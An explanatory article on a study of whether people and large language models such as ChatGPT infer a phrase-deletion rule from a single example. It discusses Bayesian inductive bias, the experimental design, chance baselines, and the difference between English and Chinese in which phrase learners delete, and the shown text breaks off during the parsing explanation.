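# Inferring a hidden rule from one example: how large language models compare with people

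## What can anyone learn from a single example?

Inductive inference is reasoning from particular cases to a general rule. A child does this on hearing a new word. A large language model, a program that learns from a vast amount of text to predict what comes next, does something like this when a user gives it a worked example and asks for another of the same sort. Psychologists and computer scientists often study a simple version, in which the learner sees one example of a hidden rule and has to apply the rule to a new case. Many rules fit any one example, so researchers can use the answer to see which rules the learner favours and compare people with machines.

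In *Active Use of Latent Constituency Representation*, Liu, Xiang and Ding (2024) gave native speakers of English and Chinese, and ChatGPT, a puzzle about a man named John who has a peculiar way of speaking. In the demonstration, John says "she had" for "She had an idea". The solver then has to work out what he would say for a test sentence, "We put some orders together". The wording of the puzzle does not mention deletion or grammar. The study repeated the puzzle with hundreds of other sentences in the same slots. *Nature Human Behaviour* published a revised version as *Active use of latent tree-structured sentence representation* (2025).

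The demonstration removes "an idea" from "John has an idea". The rule could be to remove the noun phrase (a group of words built around a noun), the last two words, the third and fourth words, or everything after the verb. All four rules fit the demonstration perfectly.

| Rule | What John would say | Words he drops |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the first two words | We put | some orders together |
| Drop everything after the verb | We put | some orders together |
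| Drop the last two words | We put some | orders together |
| Drop the noun phrase after the verb | We put together | some orders |
| Drop the third and fourth words | We put together | some orders |
| Drop the words "an idea" wherever they occur | We put some orders together | none |

The six rules give only four different answers. "We put together" seems to come from attending to grammar, but counting words would also produce it. Which rules agree depends on the test sentence. For "The old man looked at the window", dropping the last two words and dropping the noun phrase after the verb now both give "The old man looked at", while keeping the first two words gives "The old" and dropping everything after the verb gives "The old man looked". An experimenter who wants to know which rule a learner has in mind therefore needs many test sentences, chosen to distinguish the rival rules.

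The list of possible rules also has no natural end. "An" and "idea" both begin with a vowel, so perhaps John drops words that begin with vowels, in which case he would say "We put some together". Hardly anyone would guess this, but it fits the demonstration as well as the noun-phrase rule does. The rule doesn't have to involve deletion either. In the peer-review file of *Active Use of Latent Tree-structured Sentence Representation*, Liu and colleagues report that in about 17 per cent of trials with newspaper sentences, people added words, reordered them or left the sentence as it was.

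### What the example contributes

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, makes it possible to separate what the example contributes from what the learner does. Write *h* for a candidate rule and *d* for the demonstration. The learner starts with a prior probability P(h), a degree of belief in the rule before seeing any example, and ends with a posterior probability:

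$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(d \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

The term P(d | h) is the probability of the demonstration if the rule is true. Given "She had an idea", the rule "keep the first two words" yields "She had" every time, so this probability is 1. A rule that yields anything else has probability 0. With only ones and zeros in play, the formula reduces to dividing each surviving rule's prior by the sum of the survivors' priors. Suppose a learner considers four rules, with invented priors:

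| Rule | Prior | Fits? | Posterior | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the noun phrase after the verb | 0.4 | yes | 0.44 | We put together |
| Keep the first two words | 0.3 | yes | 0.33 | We put |
| Drop everything after the verb | 0.2 | yes | 0.22 | We put |
| Drop the first two words | 0.1 | no | 0 | (none) |

The demonstration eliminated one rule but left the relative odds of the remaining three unchanged at 4 to 3 to 2. Any ranking the learner acts on therefore came from the learner. A preference among rules that fit the examples equally well is called an inductive bias, and answers to one-example puzzles mostly reflect it.

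Answers are an imperfect record of what a learner believes. In the table, the most probable rule gives "We put together", but the other two surviving rules both give "We put", and their probabilities add up to 0.56. A learner who uses only the most probable rule will therefore answer "We put together", while one who weighs all the rules will answer "We put", even if they hold the same beliefs. People often do neither, and instead give each answer about as often as they think it is right. Liu and colleagues ran ChatGPT at a temperature of 0, which removes nearly all randomness from its responses, so asking it the same puzzle a hundred times would reveal little about its second choice, and the variation has to come from changing the sentences.

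The ones and zeros also depend on each rule being exact. "She" is a noun phrase too, so a rule that read "drop some noun phrase", with the choice left to chance, would produce "She had" only half the time. Its weight would fall from 0.4 to 0.2, and "keep the first two words" would become the favourite. Vague rules pay for their vagueness even on one example. (None of this requires that people or models actually calculate with Bayes' rule. It is a way of keeping the accounts.)

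### If someone chose the example to help

So far the calculation has assumed that the demonstration sentence would have been the same whichever rule was true. Teachers do not work like that. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, model a teacher who picks examples to make the learner believe the right rule, and a learner who knows this and reasons backwards from the choice. In symbols, the teacher's probability of choosing an example rises with the belief it would produce:

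$$P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h) \propto P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d)^{\alpha}$$

Here α sets how strongly the teacher favours the most helpful examples. The learner uses the teacher's probabilities in Bayes' rule in place of the ones and zeros.

This can change the answer to John's puzzle. Suppose a teacher could have used either "She had an idea" or "The old man fed the cat". On the sentence about the cat, keeping the first two words leaves "The old", while both of the other surviving rules leave "The old man fed". A teacher with the first-two-words rule in mind should lean towards the cat, since that example would raise the learner's belief in the rule from 0.33 to certainty. With α at 1, this teacher picks "She had an idea" with probability 0.33 / (0.33 + 1), or 0.25. For the noun-phrase rule the two beliefs are 0.44 and 0.67, for the after-the-verb rule 0.22 and 0.33, and in both cases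 the probability comes to 0.4. A learner who sees "She had an idea" anyway has some reason to doubt the first-two-words rule. Multiplying by the priors and rescaling gives 0.51 for the noun-phrase rule, 0.24 for the first-two-words rule and 0.25 for the after-the-verb rule. "We put together" now edges ahead, 0.51 to 0.49, though the priors and the demonstration are the same as before. (This is one round of the reasoning. The full model repeats it until the numbers settle.)

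People do teach in roughly this way, even with only one example. Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*, asked 151 people to convey three short bead patterns by making a single ten-bead necklace. Many necklaces contain the same three patterns, but some also fit more wrong sets of three than others. In one illustration, a simple necklace fit 13 wrong sets and a more jumbled one fit 46. The teachers made simpler necklaces than would be expected by chance. In a second experiment, with 295 people, learners were better at identifying the patterns from those necklaces than from randomly chosen ones that contained the same patterns.

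It is less clear whether learners reliably consider where an example came from. A weaker assumption than helpfulness is that someone drew the example at random from the cases that fit the rule. This favours narrow rules. Among the numbers up to 100 there are ten multiples of ten and fifty even numbers, so a random draw produces 20 with probability 1/10 under one rule and 1/50 under the other. Psychologists call this preference for the narrower rule the size principle. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that people followed it more often when he made the random draw explicit, but not consistently. The size principle cannot separate the exact rules in John's puzzle, because each allows only one output per sentence. A belief that the example was chosen to be helpful could still favour one of them, but the puzzle leaves open whether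 it was. It presents "she had" as something John says, not as a lesson, though participants know that an experimenter picked it. Two learners with the same priors could therefore infer different rules because only one of them treats the demonstration as a hint.

### Phrases and trees

Some of the rules above rest on grammar, though not on much of it. A constituent, or phrase, is a group of words that forms one unit in the structure of a sentence. A rough test is whether a single word can stand in for the group. In "The old man looked at the window", "he" can replace "the old man" and "it" can replace "the window", but nothing can replace "man looked at". A noun phrase (NP) has a noun at its core, as "the window" does; a prepositional phrase (PP) has a preposition, as in "at the window"; and a verb phrase (VP) has a verb, as in "looked at the window". Phrases sit inside other phrases, and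 linguists draw the nesting as a tree. In brackets, with S for the whole sentence:

[S [NP The old man] [VP looked [PP at [NP the window]]]]

Every labelled bracket is a node in the tree. The node immediately above another is its parent, and a node immediately below is its child. In the sentence about the window, the prepositional phrase is a child of the verb phrase, and "the window" is a child of the prepositional phrase, which makes it a grandchild of the verb phrase. In "She had an idea", "an idea" is a child of the verb phrase. A learner could therefore take John's rule to be about noun phrases or about whatever phrase sits directly inside the verb phrase. Both readings fit the demonstration, but they give different results for the sentence about the window. The first gives "The old man looked at", and the second gives "The old man looked".

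In "We put some orders together", "some orders" is a constituent, but "orders together" is not. On the usual analysis, "some orders together" is not a constituent either, because "some orders" and "together" are separate phrases side by side within the verb phrase. John's guess, "We put", may seem sensible, but it deletes two phrases instead of one.

In their demonstrations, Liu and colleagues always deleted a constituent (a complete phrase), and the remaining words were generally not a proper sentence. A reviewer asked what would happen if the deleted words were not a constituent. The reply, in the review file of *Active Use of Latent Tree-structured Sentence Representation*, was that people and ChatGPT both tend by default to produce grammatical, meaningful strings of words, which are usually constituents. If a demonstration left a complete phrase behind, a participant could type another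 complete phrase out of habit, having hardly looked at the example. An ungrammatical remainder forces participants to work against that habit. Because the deleted words always form a constituent, a phrase rule always fits the demonstration, so the experiment measures how readily learners adopt that rule when it competes with counting and other shortcuts.

### One example in a prompt

People approach John's puzzle with a lifetime of language experience, while a model relies on its training. The most important part is pretraining, the long first stage in which a computer adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) until it predicts the next word well across an enormous body of text. By the time a user types in the puzzle, the parameters are fixed. Liu and colleagues used an early ChatGPT model, gpt-35-turbo-0301, without changing its parameters, and sent every puzzle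 as a separate prompt. If the response still depends on the demonstration, the model is doing in-context learning, which means it adapts to examples in its prompt without changing its parameters.

A one-shot prompt contains one worked example, and a few-shot prompt contains a handful. The people in the study each answered 24 puzzles, but they weren't told the expected answers and were asked to treat each puzzle separately, so their task was also one-shot.

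Each new example can eliminate more rules. If John's demonstration also shortened "The old man fed the cat" to "The old man fed", it would eliminate "keep the first two words". The probability of the noun-phrase rule would rise to 0.67 and that of the after-the-verb rule to 0.33. One more well-chosen example would separate those two, and learners who started with quite different priors would then agree. Agreement after one example is therefore better evidence of a shared bias than agreement after many, which may show only that both learners can use evidence. This is why the experiment gives learners so little information.

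People and language models favour some of the same rules. On deletion puzzles, Liu and colleagues found that both tend to remove whole phrases. The match is poorer with numbers. In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) found that people readily extend a concept from a single number, while OpenAI's GPT-o1-mini mostly does not.

Even where the biases match, the learners may have inferred different rules. John's "We put together" could come from a learner who recognizes a noun phrase or from one who counts to four. A commenter on *LLMs and tree-structuring* (2025), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, raised a harder version of the problem. The words of a phrase usually belong together in meaning and often appear together in text, so a learner who looked only for words that go together would delete many of the same strings as one who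 had worked out the sentence's whole tree structure.

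## Do people and language models delete whole phrases?

Liu and colleagues first measured how often people and models delete whole phrases, because telling apart the rules behind an answer such as "We put together" is only worthwhile if such deletions are common.

### How the experiment ran

Participants worked online. Each trial showed one demonstration and one test sentence, and the next trial appeared only after the participant typed what John would say. Neither the puzzle nor the instructions mentioned deletion or grammar. The instructions, which Liu and colleagues reproduce in the supplement to *Active use of latent tree-structured sentence representation*, ended with "Just try your best." Liu and colleagues also reminded participants on every trial that it was independent of the earlier ones.

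The preprint covers 338 people and the published article 372. The difference matches a group of 34 bilinguals whom Liu and colleagues added at a reviewer's suggestion, as they explain in the *Peer Review File*, the journal's public record of the exchange with its referees. With them, the three language groups come out equal:

| Material | Native English speakers | Native Chinese speakers | Bilinguals, tested in English |
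|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper sentences, demonstration deletes a noun phrase (Dataset 1) | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Matched sentences (Dataset 2) | – | 30 | 30 |
| Newspaper sentences, demonstration deletes any phrase (Dataset 3) | 30 | 30 | – |
| Twelve newspaper sentences, each with many demonstrations | 34 | 34 | 34 |
| Sentences with two possible structures | 30 | – | 30 |
| Total | 124 | 124 | 124 |

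The bilinguals were native Chinese speakers who had passed College English Test 6, a national examination in China. Nobody took part in more than one experiment. Each person usually received 24 puzzles, but 36 in the experiment with many demonstrations. In the preprint, Liu and colleagues excluded 23 people, eight who had given the same answer to every question and fifteen who had typed random characters. Neither criterion depends on whether an answer deleted a phrase, so the exclusions are unlikely to have biased the result.

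The newspaper sentences come from the Penn Treebank for English and the Chinese Treebank, two collections of newspaper and magazine text with hand-marked trees. Liu and colleagues excluded every sentence that contained a named entity, a number or punctuation in the middle. They kept sentences of 4 to 15 English words or Chinese characters and asked native speakers to remove ungrammatical ones. That left 1,251 English and 1,175 Chinese sentences, averaging a little over eight words. These are shorter and simpler than most sentences in news reports.

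In Dataset 1, the demonstration always removed a noun phrase of at least two words that sat directly inside a verb phrase, as "an idea" does in "She had an idea". The test sentence had to contain a noun phrase of at least two words at any depth inside a verb phrase. In Dataset 3, the demonstration could remove a phrase of any type. The test sentence had to contain a phrase of the same type as the deleted one and a phrase with the same type of parent, so that a learner who had inferred either kind of rule would have something to delete.

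A program randomly drew 24 demonstrations and 24 test sentences for each person. In English, Dataset 1 has 807 possible demonstrations and 942 possible test sentences, or about 760,000 pairings. Thirty people answering 24 puzzles each saw at most 720 of these, and ChatGPT worked on a separate random draw. The study therefore compares average rates rather than people's and the model's answers to the same newspaper puzzles. When a reviewer asked whether particular sentences regularly led to non-phrase answers, Liu and colleagues replied that they could not check this for the newspaper sentences, because each participant had received a different set.

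### The models

The main model was gpt-35-turbo-0301, a March 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which Liu and colleagues used through Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. For each language, it answered 7,200 puzzles from Dataset 1 and 7,200 from Dataset 3. Liu and colleagues grouped each set of 7,200 answers into 300 "runs" of 24 to match the human format. Because every puzzle had a separate prompt and the output had almost no randomness, two runs differ only in the sentences they contain. The spread between runs therefore measures how much the sentences matter, while the spread between people also includes differences between individuals.

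Four other models each answered 720 puzzles, all from Dataset 3: GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet, Gemini 1 Pro and the instruction-following version of Llama 3 70B. All five models date from 2023 or 2024. Microsoft listed 27 January 2025 as the main model's retirement date on Azure, so the central experiment is hard to repeat exactly.

### Scoring an answer

Liu and colleagues compared each answer with the test sentence and treated the missing words as the deletion. An answer of "We put together" therefore counts as deleting a constituent, and an answer of "We put some" does not. Answers that added words or removed none went into a third class called "other". The constituent rate is then

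$$\text{constituent rate} = \frac{\text{answers whose deleted words form one complete constituent}}{\text{all answers}}$$

Since the denominator includes the "other" answers, someone who rewrites a sentence lowers the rate just as much as someone who deletes "orders together".

The deleted words are occasionally ambiguous. An answer of "We gave the bone" to "We gave the dog the bone" could come from removing "the dog" or "dog the", and only "the dog" is a phrase. The treebank's parse trees are a larger source of error. A person may delete what feels like a unit, but it won't count as a phrase if the treebank's annotators did not bracket it that way. Liu and colleagues raise this as a possible reason why rates on newspaper sentences fall well short of 100 per cent.

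### What random deletion would achieve

A constituent rate of 0.5 is hard to interpret without knowing what a learner with no preference for phrases would score. Liu and colleagues estimated this chance level with a Monte Carlo test, which uses many random trials instead of a formula. A program removed a random run of adjacent words from every test sentence, computed the constituent rate for the whole set, and repeated this process for a total of 1,000 trials. If A of the 1,000 simulated rates exceed the real one, the p-value is (A + 1)/1001. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/1001, just under 0.001, which occurs when no simulated rate exceeds the real one.

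The chance level depends on a detail of scoring. A sentence of *n* words contains n(n + 1)/2 runs of adjacent words, so an eight-word sentence has 36. If every phrase splits into exactly two parts, the sentence's tree is binary and has 15 nodes, eight for the single words and seven for groups of two or more.

| Treatment of single words | Possible deletions | Constituents among them | Chance level |
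|---|---|---|---|
| They count as constituents | 36 | 15 | 0.42 |
| Neither the program nor the scoring considers them | 28 | 7 | 0.25 |
| The program may delete one, but it scores as a miss | 36 | 7 | 0.19 |

(Ruling out deletion of the whole sentence lowers each figure by two or three points.) If single-word deletions are excluded, the chance level for a binary tree is 2/n, where n is the number of words in the sentence, so it falls from 0.5 for a four-word sentence to 0.13 for a fifteen-word one.

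Hand-marked trees are usually flatter than binary ones. The usual bracketing of "The old man looked at the broken window" has five phrases of two or more words: the whole sentence, "the old man", "looked at the broken window", "at the broken window" and "the broken window". A binary tree would add two more, such as "old man" and "broken window". With five phrases, the middle row of the table becomes 5 out of 28, or 0.18.

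Liu and colleagues never state whether they counted single words as constituents. Their definitions lean towards leaving them out, since they describe words as the leaves of the tree and constituents as the groupings above them. For the usual tree of "John found the cat", they list only "found the cat" and "the cat" as constituents. In the *Peer Review File* they also report a separate figure for "multiword" deletions that were not constituents, which suggests that their other figures include single-word deletions. The code could show which approach they took, but y1ny notes on the study's GitHub page, *Word Deletion Task*, that the code and data do not fully match the published article. The release also lacks the marked trees because the treebanks are not public.

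The uncertainty affects how impressive a given rate looks more than whether it passes the test. With 7,200 answers, the simulated rates vary so little that a real rate about two percentage points above their average is enough for p < 0.001. With the 720 puzzles in a human experiment, the rate has to be closer to five points above. A significant result for ChatGPT could therefore in principle reflect a very slight preference.

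### Results on newspaper sentences

People and ChatGPT both deleted complete phrases more often than the random program did, in English and in Chinese, on Dataset 1 and on Dataset 3 (p < 0.001 for every comparison). Liu and colleagues report generally consistent results for the four other models on Dataset 3.

The size of the preference is clearest for people, because the *Peer Review File* breaks down their answers. On Dataset 1, participants deleted nothing in 17.2 per cent of trials and removed a string of several words that was not a phrase in another 7.3 per cent. In most of the remaining trials they removed a complete phrase, but these also include any answers that removed a stray word or several separate pieces, so the human constituent rate on Dataset 1 is at most about 0.755. Liu and colleagues describe the rates on newspaper sentences as "often below 0.75".

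The 7.3 per cent figure is more informative because it does not depend on how the study scores single words. In an eight-word sentence with a binary tree, 21 of the 28 runs of two or more words are not phrases, so a multiword deletion chosen at random would remove a non-phrase three times out of four. If people were ignoring phrases in this way, a figure of 7.3 per cent would mean that they removed multiword strings in only about 10 per cent of trials. That is implausible, because every demonstration in Dataset 1 removed at least two words.

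Random deletion is a weak baseline, however, because it treats every position in the sentence alike, while English phrases tend to nest towards the end. In "The old man looked at the broken window", dropping the last three, four or five words removes a complete phrase, and only dropping the last two, six or seven fails. On sentences like this one, a learner who had noticed only that John leaves off the ends of his sentences, and who picked one of those six options at random, would remove a complete phrase half the time. A random multiword run that leaves something of the sentence is a complete phrase only 4 times in 27. People's very low rate of multiword misses is hard to explain this way. The explanation is harder to rule out for ChatGPT, whose constituent rate on Dataset 1 was 0.618 in English and 0.473 in Chinese.

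More than half of ChatGPT's Chinese answers therefore failed to remove exactly one phrase. Liu and colleagues write that ChatGPT prefers to delete constituents, meaning that it does so more often than it deletes other strings and more often than chance. A reader could easily think the claim is stronger than that. Some of the failures are answers that delete nothing, and how often these occur varies with the wording of the puzzle. Sentence structure also affects the results. People do better on the short matched sentences, while in the preprint ChatGPT does so only in English.

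On the English version of Dataset 1, the Chinese speakers of English had a higher constituent rate than the native English speakers (p = 0.011) and than ChatGPT (p < 0.001). Liu and colleagues do not explain why the bilinguals did better than the native speakers. People who learned English in a classroom may be quicker to see a puzzle about sentences as one about grammar. But the native speakers were also older, with an average age of 31 compared with 23 across the whole study, so the groups differ in more than their schooling in grammar.

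### Did people learn as they went along?

Participants did 24 puzzles in a row, so even without being told the right answers, they could have settled on a rule such as "John leaves out a chunk" by the fifth puzzle and applied it more confidently from then on. To check for this, Liu and colleagues computed the constituent rate separately for the first puzzle, the second and so on. The rate was above chance at every position and did not differ significantly between positions in English (p = 0.626) or in Chinese (p = 0.206).

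This rules out a large improvement but not a small one, because only 28 people per language remained after the exclusions, which gives each position a standard error of roughly nine percentage points. The analysis also tested for any difference among the 24 rates, which takes more data than testing for a steady rise. Still, a change from guessing to deleting phrases would have been visible, and the rate was already above chance on the first puzzle, when people had nothing yet to learn from.

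### More than one demonstration

A reviewer asked what would happen if ChatGPT received several demonstrations at once. Liu and colleagues ran the test with up to five, according to their reply in the *Peer Review File* (the captions in the published supplement mention two to four), and found these constituent rates:

| Material | One demonstration | Several demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset 1, English | 0.618 | 0.780 |
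| Dataset 1, Chinese | 0.473 | 0.515 |
| Dataset 3, English | 0.550 | 0.702 |
| Dataset 3, Chinese | 0.479 | 0.513 |

They describe the improvement as slight. In English it is fairly substantial, with the share of answers that miss falling from 38 to 22 per cent on Dataset 1. In Chinese that share falls only from 53 to 49 per cent.

In Chinese, extra demonstrations hardly raised the rate, so ambiguity in the demonstration probably accounts for only a small part of the misses. If most misses came from rival rules, such as keeping the first two words, extra demonstrations should have ruled out many of those rules and raised the rate. The other misses might come from answers that rephrase the sentence, or from strings that the model handles as units but the Chinese Treebank does not bracket.

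There is no comparable human figure, because the people in the study saw only one demonstration per puzzle. It would be useful to know whether a second and third demonstration would bring them close to 100 per cent, or whether they too would level off.

### Learners that start from nothing

Liu and colleagues tested whether the task is so easy that any learner could pick out phrases after one example by looking at the words and their positions. They trained a network that had no experience of language beyond individual words.

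In the preprint this was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a kind of neural network that processes a sentence one word at a time and keeps a running summary. Each word was represented by a vector, a list of numbers that earlier researchers had computed from the contexts in which the word appears in large amounts of text. A second set of numbers encoded the word's position in the sentence. The network output the positions of the first and last words to remove. Liu and colleagues trained it on between one and 700 demonstrations, scored it on 100 test sentences, and repeated this ten times for each condition.

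After one demonstration, the LSTM's constituent rate was not significantly above chance on either dataset in either language. On Dataset 1, it reached the rate of people and ChatGPT after about 50 demonstrations. On Dataset 3, it did so after about ten in English, but in Chinese it was still below the human rate after 700.

A reviewer with a background in parsing suggested GPT-2 as a better comparison, because it shares ChatGPT's basic architecture, the transformer. Liu and colleagues adopted the suggestion for the published version, but they used GPT-2's architecture without the training on millions of web pages that OpenAI's 2019 release had received. Like the LSTM, their GPT-2 started with only word vectors and positions. On Dataset 1 it matched ChatGPT after about 100 training examples and people after about 500. On Dataset 3 it needed about 100 and 3,000. That it needed more examples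 to match people than to match ChatGPT is another sign that people delete phrases more often. After still more training on Dataset 1 it overtook ChatGPT, though it never learned the difference between English and Chinese that people and ChatGPT show in their choice of phrase.

In the published article, Liu and colleagues use these results to argue that a learner without knowledge of phrases needs hundreds of examples to do what people and ChatGPT do with one. But that number depends a good deal on the learner. The LSTM managed English Dataset 3 with about ten examples, and replacing it with GPT-2 made the gap look much wider.

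The supplement to *Active use of latent tree-structured sentence representation* describes GPT-2's rate with one example as "not higher than chance", which seems to contradict the p-values it reports, since three of the four are highly significant. They are 0.002 for English and 0.004 for Chinese on Dataset 1, and 0.166 and 0.004 on Dataset 3.

The explanation is the type of test. In the first revision, Liu and colleagues used one-sided tests, which check only whether a rate is above chance, and GPT-2's was not. The journal accepts one-sided tests only for preregistered studies, whose authors publicly commit to their analysis in advance, so Liu and colleagues switched to two-sided tests, which detect a difference in either direction. Doubling the smallest one-sided p-value, 1/1001, gives 0.002, and other results in the study did move from "p < 0.001" to "p = 0.002" after the switch. GPT-2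 was not above chance but clearly differed from it, so after one example the untrained network must have deleted phrases less often than a program removing words at random.

The network may do worse than random deletion because the demonstrations in Dataset 1 always removed at least two words. If it learned only to remove a string of about that length, it would rarely remove a single word. If single words count as phrases, it would then miss the easiest hits, and its expected rate in an eight-word sentence would fall from 0.42 towards 0.25. This explanation, if right, would also be mild evidence that the study does count single words, although its definitions hint otherwise. Either way, a baseline that does worse than random deletion is easy to beat.

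### What the baselines control for

A reviewer with expertise in language models had already called the LSTM "not particularly informative". On this view, the LSTM shows little more than that someone has to learn the task. The reviewer also wondered how much linguistic knowledge a task requires if a small network can master it in about 50 examples. Participants who recognized a grammar exercise, the reviewer added, might apply what they had learned at school.

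Liu and colleagues replied that the rate stayed flat across the 24 trials, which they took to show that people were not working out a grammatical strategy as they went. They added that the networks received the correct answers during training, while people and ChatGPT never did. That difference is a fair point, and it makes the one-example performance of people and ChatGPT more striking. But the flat rate does not answer the objection about schooling, because someone who thinks "this is about noun phrases" on the first puzzle, and keeps thinking so, will also produce a flat rate.

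The same reviewer doubted that the LSTM's failure could show that word properties do not explain the deletions. Liu and colleagues replied that the network would easily have learned a simple habit, such as removing words related in meaning to those removed in the demonstration, but they withdrew the disputed sentence along with the LSTM. In the abstract of the published article, which *LLMs and tree-structuring* reprints, they still maintain that models with access only to word properties and positions cannot explain the results. That is true of such models after one example, but after a few hundred examples with the answers supplied, such a model deletes phrases as often as ChatGPT does. The network may learn something about phrases during training, so its success does not show that the task requires no knowledge of them.

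The deeper problem is that the comparison sets learners with vast experience of language against one with almost none. Experience can teach a learner a lot about language short of grammar. In Language Log's *Latent trees*, the linguist Mark Liberman recalls a 2003 demonstration in which he counted pairs of neighbouring words in about a billion words of medical text. "Sickle cell" occurred 10,561 times and "cell anemia" 2,422 times, which correctly groups "sickle" with "cell" in "sickle cell anemia". "Rat bile" occurred 203 times and "bile duct" 22,366 times, which groups "bile" with "duct" in "rat bile duct". Liberman argues that, with enough text, counts like these reveal which words belong together without anyone telling the program what a phrase is.

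The untrained networks had a little of this information because their word vectors came from text, but they had to learn how to use it from the puzzles. A fairer comparison would be a model that starts with counts of which words occur together and deletes the nearby string whose words are most strongly associated. Another would be the ordinary pretrained GPT-2, which was trained on a lot of text but is far weaker than ChatGPT. Either would help to show how much of the preference for phrases comes from long exposure to which words occur together, which an LSTM or a GPT-2 trained from scratch cannot show.

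## Which rule do they infer, and why does it differ between English and Chinese?

A learner who has decided that John leaves out a whole phrase still has to decide which one. Liu and colleagues compared the two rules that fit "She had an idea" but remove different phrases from "The old man looked at the window". Under the node-category rule, John drops a phrase of the same type as the one missing from the demonstration, here the noun phrase "the window". Under the parent-category rule, he drops a phrase that sits directly inside the same type of larger phrase, here "at the window", which sits directly inside the verb phrase.

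Both rules often pick the same words. In "The old man fed the cat", "the cat" is a noun phrase and also a child of the verb phrase, so John says "The old man fed" under both rules. The rules give different results when another phrase comes between the verb phrase and the noun phrase, as the prepositional phrase does in the sentence about the window.

Only sentences of this kind reveal which rule a learner has in mind, and they are a minority of the newspaper sentences. In Dataset 1, the noun phrase sat below the top level of the verb phrase in 35.3 per cent of the test sentences that people saw and 33.2 per cent of those that ChatGPT saw. In Dataset 3, the rules give different answers when one phrase has the same type as the deleted phrase and a different phrase has the same type of parent. This happened in 23.9 per cent of the puzzles that people saw and 28.1 per cent of those that the models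 saw. Each person's 24 puzzles therefore included eight or nine informative ones in Dataset 1 and about six in Dataset 3.

### Scoring the two rules

For these informative sentences, Liu and colleagues computed an explained ratio for each rule:

$$\text{explained ratio} = \frac{\text{phrase deletions that fit the rule}}{\text{all phrase deletions}}$$

Both lines exclude answers that do not remove a complete phrase. Suppose that in six informative puzzles someone removes the equivalent of "at the window" four times, "the window" once and "looked at the window" once. The parent-category rule scores 4/6, or 0.67, and the node-category rule 1/6, or 0.17. The two don't add up to 1 because "looked at the window" fits neither rule.

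The measure slightly favours the node-category rule, because "the old man" is also a noun phrase and deleting it counts towards that rule. Apart from the whole sentence, the window sentence has four phrases of two or more words. Two are noun phrases and only one is a child of the verb phrase, so a learner who deleted one of the four at random would fit the node-category rule twice as often as the parent-category rule. Liu and colleagues compared the two ratios with each other, not with a random choice of phrase. A narrow lead for the node-category rule is therefore weak evidence that anyone prefers it, while a lead for the parent-category rule is less likely to arise by chance.

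### The difference between the languages

On Dataset 1, the parent-category rule explained more of the English answers than the node-category rule did, for both people and ChatGPT. In Chinese, the node-category rule explained more for both, though Liu and colleagues describe its lead as slight. All four comparisons had p < 0.001.

Dataset 3 gave the same split, so the pattern isn't confined to demonstrations that remove a noun phrase. The four other language models behaved much like ChatGPT. At a reviewer's request, Liu and colleagues also broke the results down by phrase type. They write in the review file of *Active use of latent tree-structured sentence representation* that the language difference generally held across types. But that breakdown includes little human data, because Dataset 3 has only about 160 informative human puzzles per language, even before answers that deleted no phrase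 are removed.

Giving ChatGPT more demonstrations did not clearly change its preference. For Dataset 1, this is expected under Bayes' rule, because every demonstration fits both rules and does not change the odds between them. A second demonstration that shortened "The cat slept on the mat" to "The cat slept" would have eliminated the node-category rule.

### Bilinguals and matched sentences

The difference could come from the speakers, the language of the puzzle or the particular sentences. To separate the effect of the speakers from that of the language, Liu and colleagues gave the English version of Dataset 1 to 30 native Chinese speakers who had learned English. These participants strongly preferred the parent-category rule, as native English speakers did, so a person's first language does not determine which rule they prefer.

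Liu and colleagues conclude that people can switch preference depending on the language they are shown. This is a reasonable interpretation, but nobody took part in both the Chinese and the English version, so the study compared groups and never observed an individual switching.

The difference between English and Chinese could still have come from the sentences themselves. Newspaper sentences in the two languages tend to have different trees, partly because English often puts modifiers after a noun ("the man at the window") while Chinese mostly puts them before it. Liu and colleagues therefore wrote 60 matched sentences in each language, 30 for demonstrations and 30 for tests. Every test sentence has the same form as "The old man looked at the window", so every puzzle is informative.

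Answers in English still favoured the parent-category rule, and answers in Chinese still favoured the node-category rule (p = 0.005 for people in Chinese, p < 0.001 for the rest). In the review file of *Active use of latent tree-structured sentence representation*, the rate at which people deleted only the noun phrase ranged from 0 to 0.333 across the English sentences and from 0.292 to 0.905 across the Chinese ones. These ranges barely overlap, which is the best evidence in the study that the language matters.

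However, the people who answered the English matched sentences were Chinese-English bilinguals, not native English speakers. Both groups grew up speaking Chinese, so a difference in first language cannot explain the result. But the evidence about native English speakers comes only from newspaper sentences, where the trees are not matched. The evidence for ChatGPT's preference in Chinese is also limited here, because ChatGPT removed exactly one phrase in fewer than half of its answers to the Chinese matched sentences.

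The English and Chinese test sentences are also less closely matched than they seem. At least ten of the 30 Chinese test sentences listed in the supplement to *Active use of latent tree-structured sentence representation* end with a place word that has no separate counterpart in the English. For example, the Chinese version of "His family lived in an old farmhouse" is, word for word, "their family live at an old farmhouse inside".

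### The network trained from scratch

The untrained GPT-2 baseline did not reproduce the split between English and Chinese. According to the review file of *Active use of latent tree-structured sentence representation*, it preferred the node-category rule in both languages, even after 3,000 training examples. By then it deleted phrases about as often as people did, but in English it chose different ones, so a similar constituent rate does not guarantee the same rule.

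The meaning of the result also depends on which answers the network learned from. John's puzzle has no single correct answer, so training a network on it requires someone to pick one. If the expected answer for the window sentence was "The old man looked at", the network prefers the node-category rule because it was trained to. If the expected answers favoured neither rule, the preference is the network's own bias. That bias would be unsurprising, because a noun phrase is fairly easy to recognize from its words, since in English it often starts with "the" or "a" and ends in a noun, while recognizing a child of the verb phrase requires some grasp of how the surrounding words fit together.

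In either case, the properties and positions of individual words, together with this training, were not enough to produce the English preference. This doesn't show that the preference requires a tree, since ChatGPT could have learned a simpler pattern from its training text.

### The parsing-strategy explanation

Liu and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from parsing, the process of working out a sentence's tree as the words arrive. A top-down parser starts with the large phrases and then fills them in, while a bottom-up parser starts with the words and builds a phrase only when it has all the parts. *Diverging neural dynamics for syntactic structure building in naturalistic speaking and listening* describes top-down parsing as counting a phrase when it opens and bottom-up parsing as counting it when it closes.

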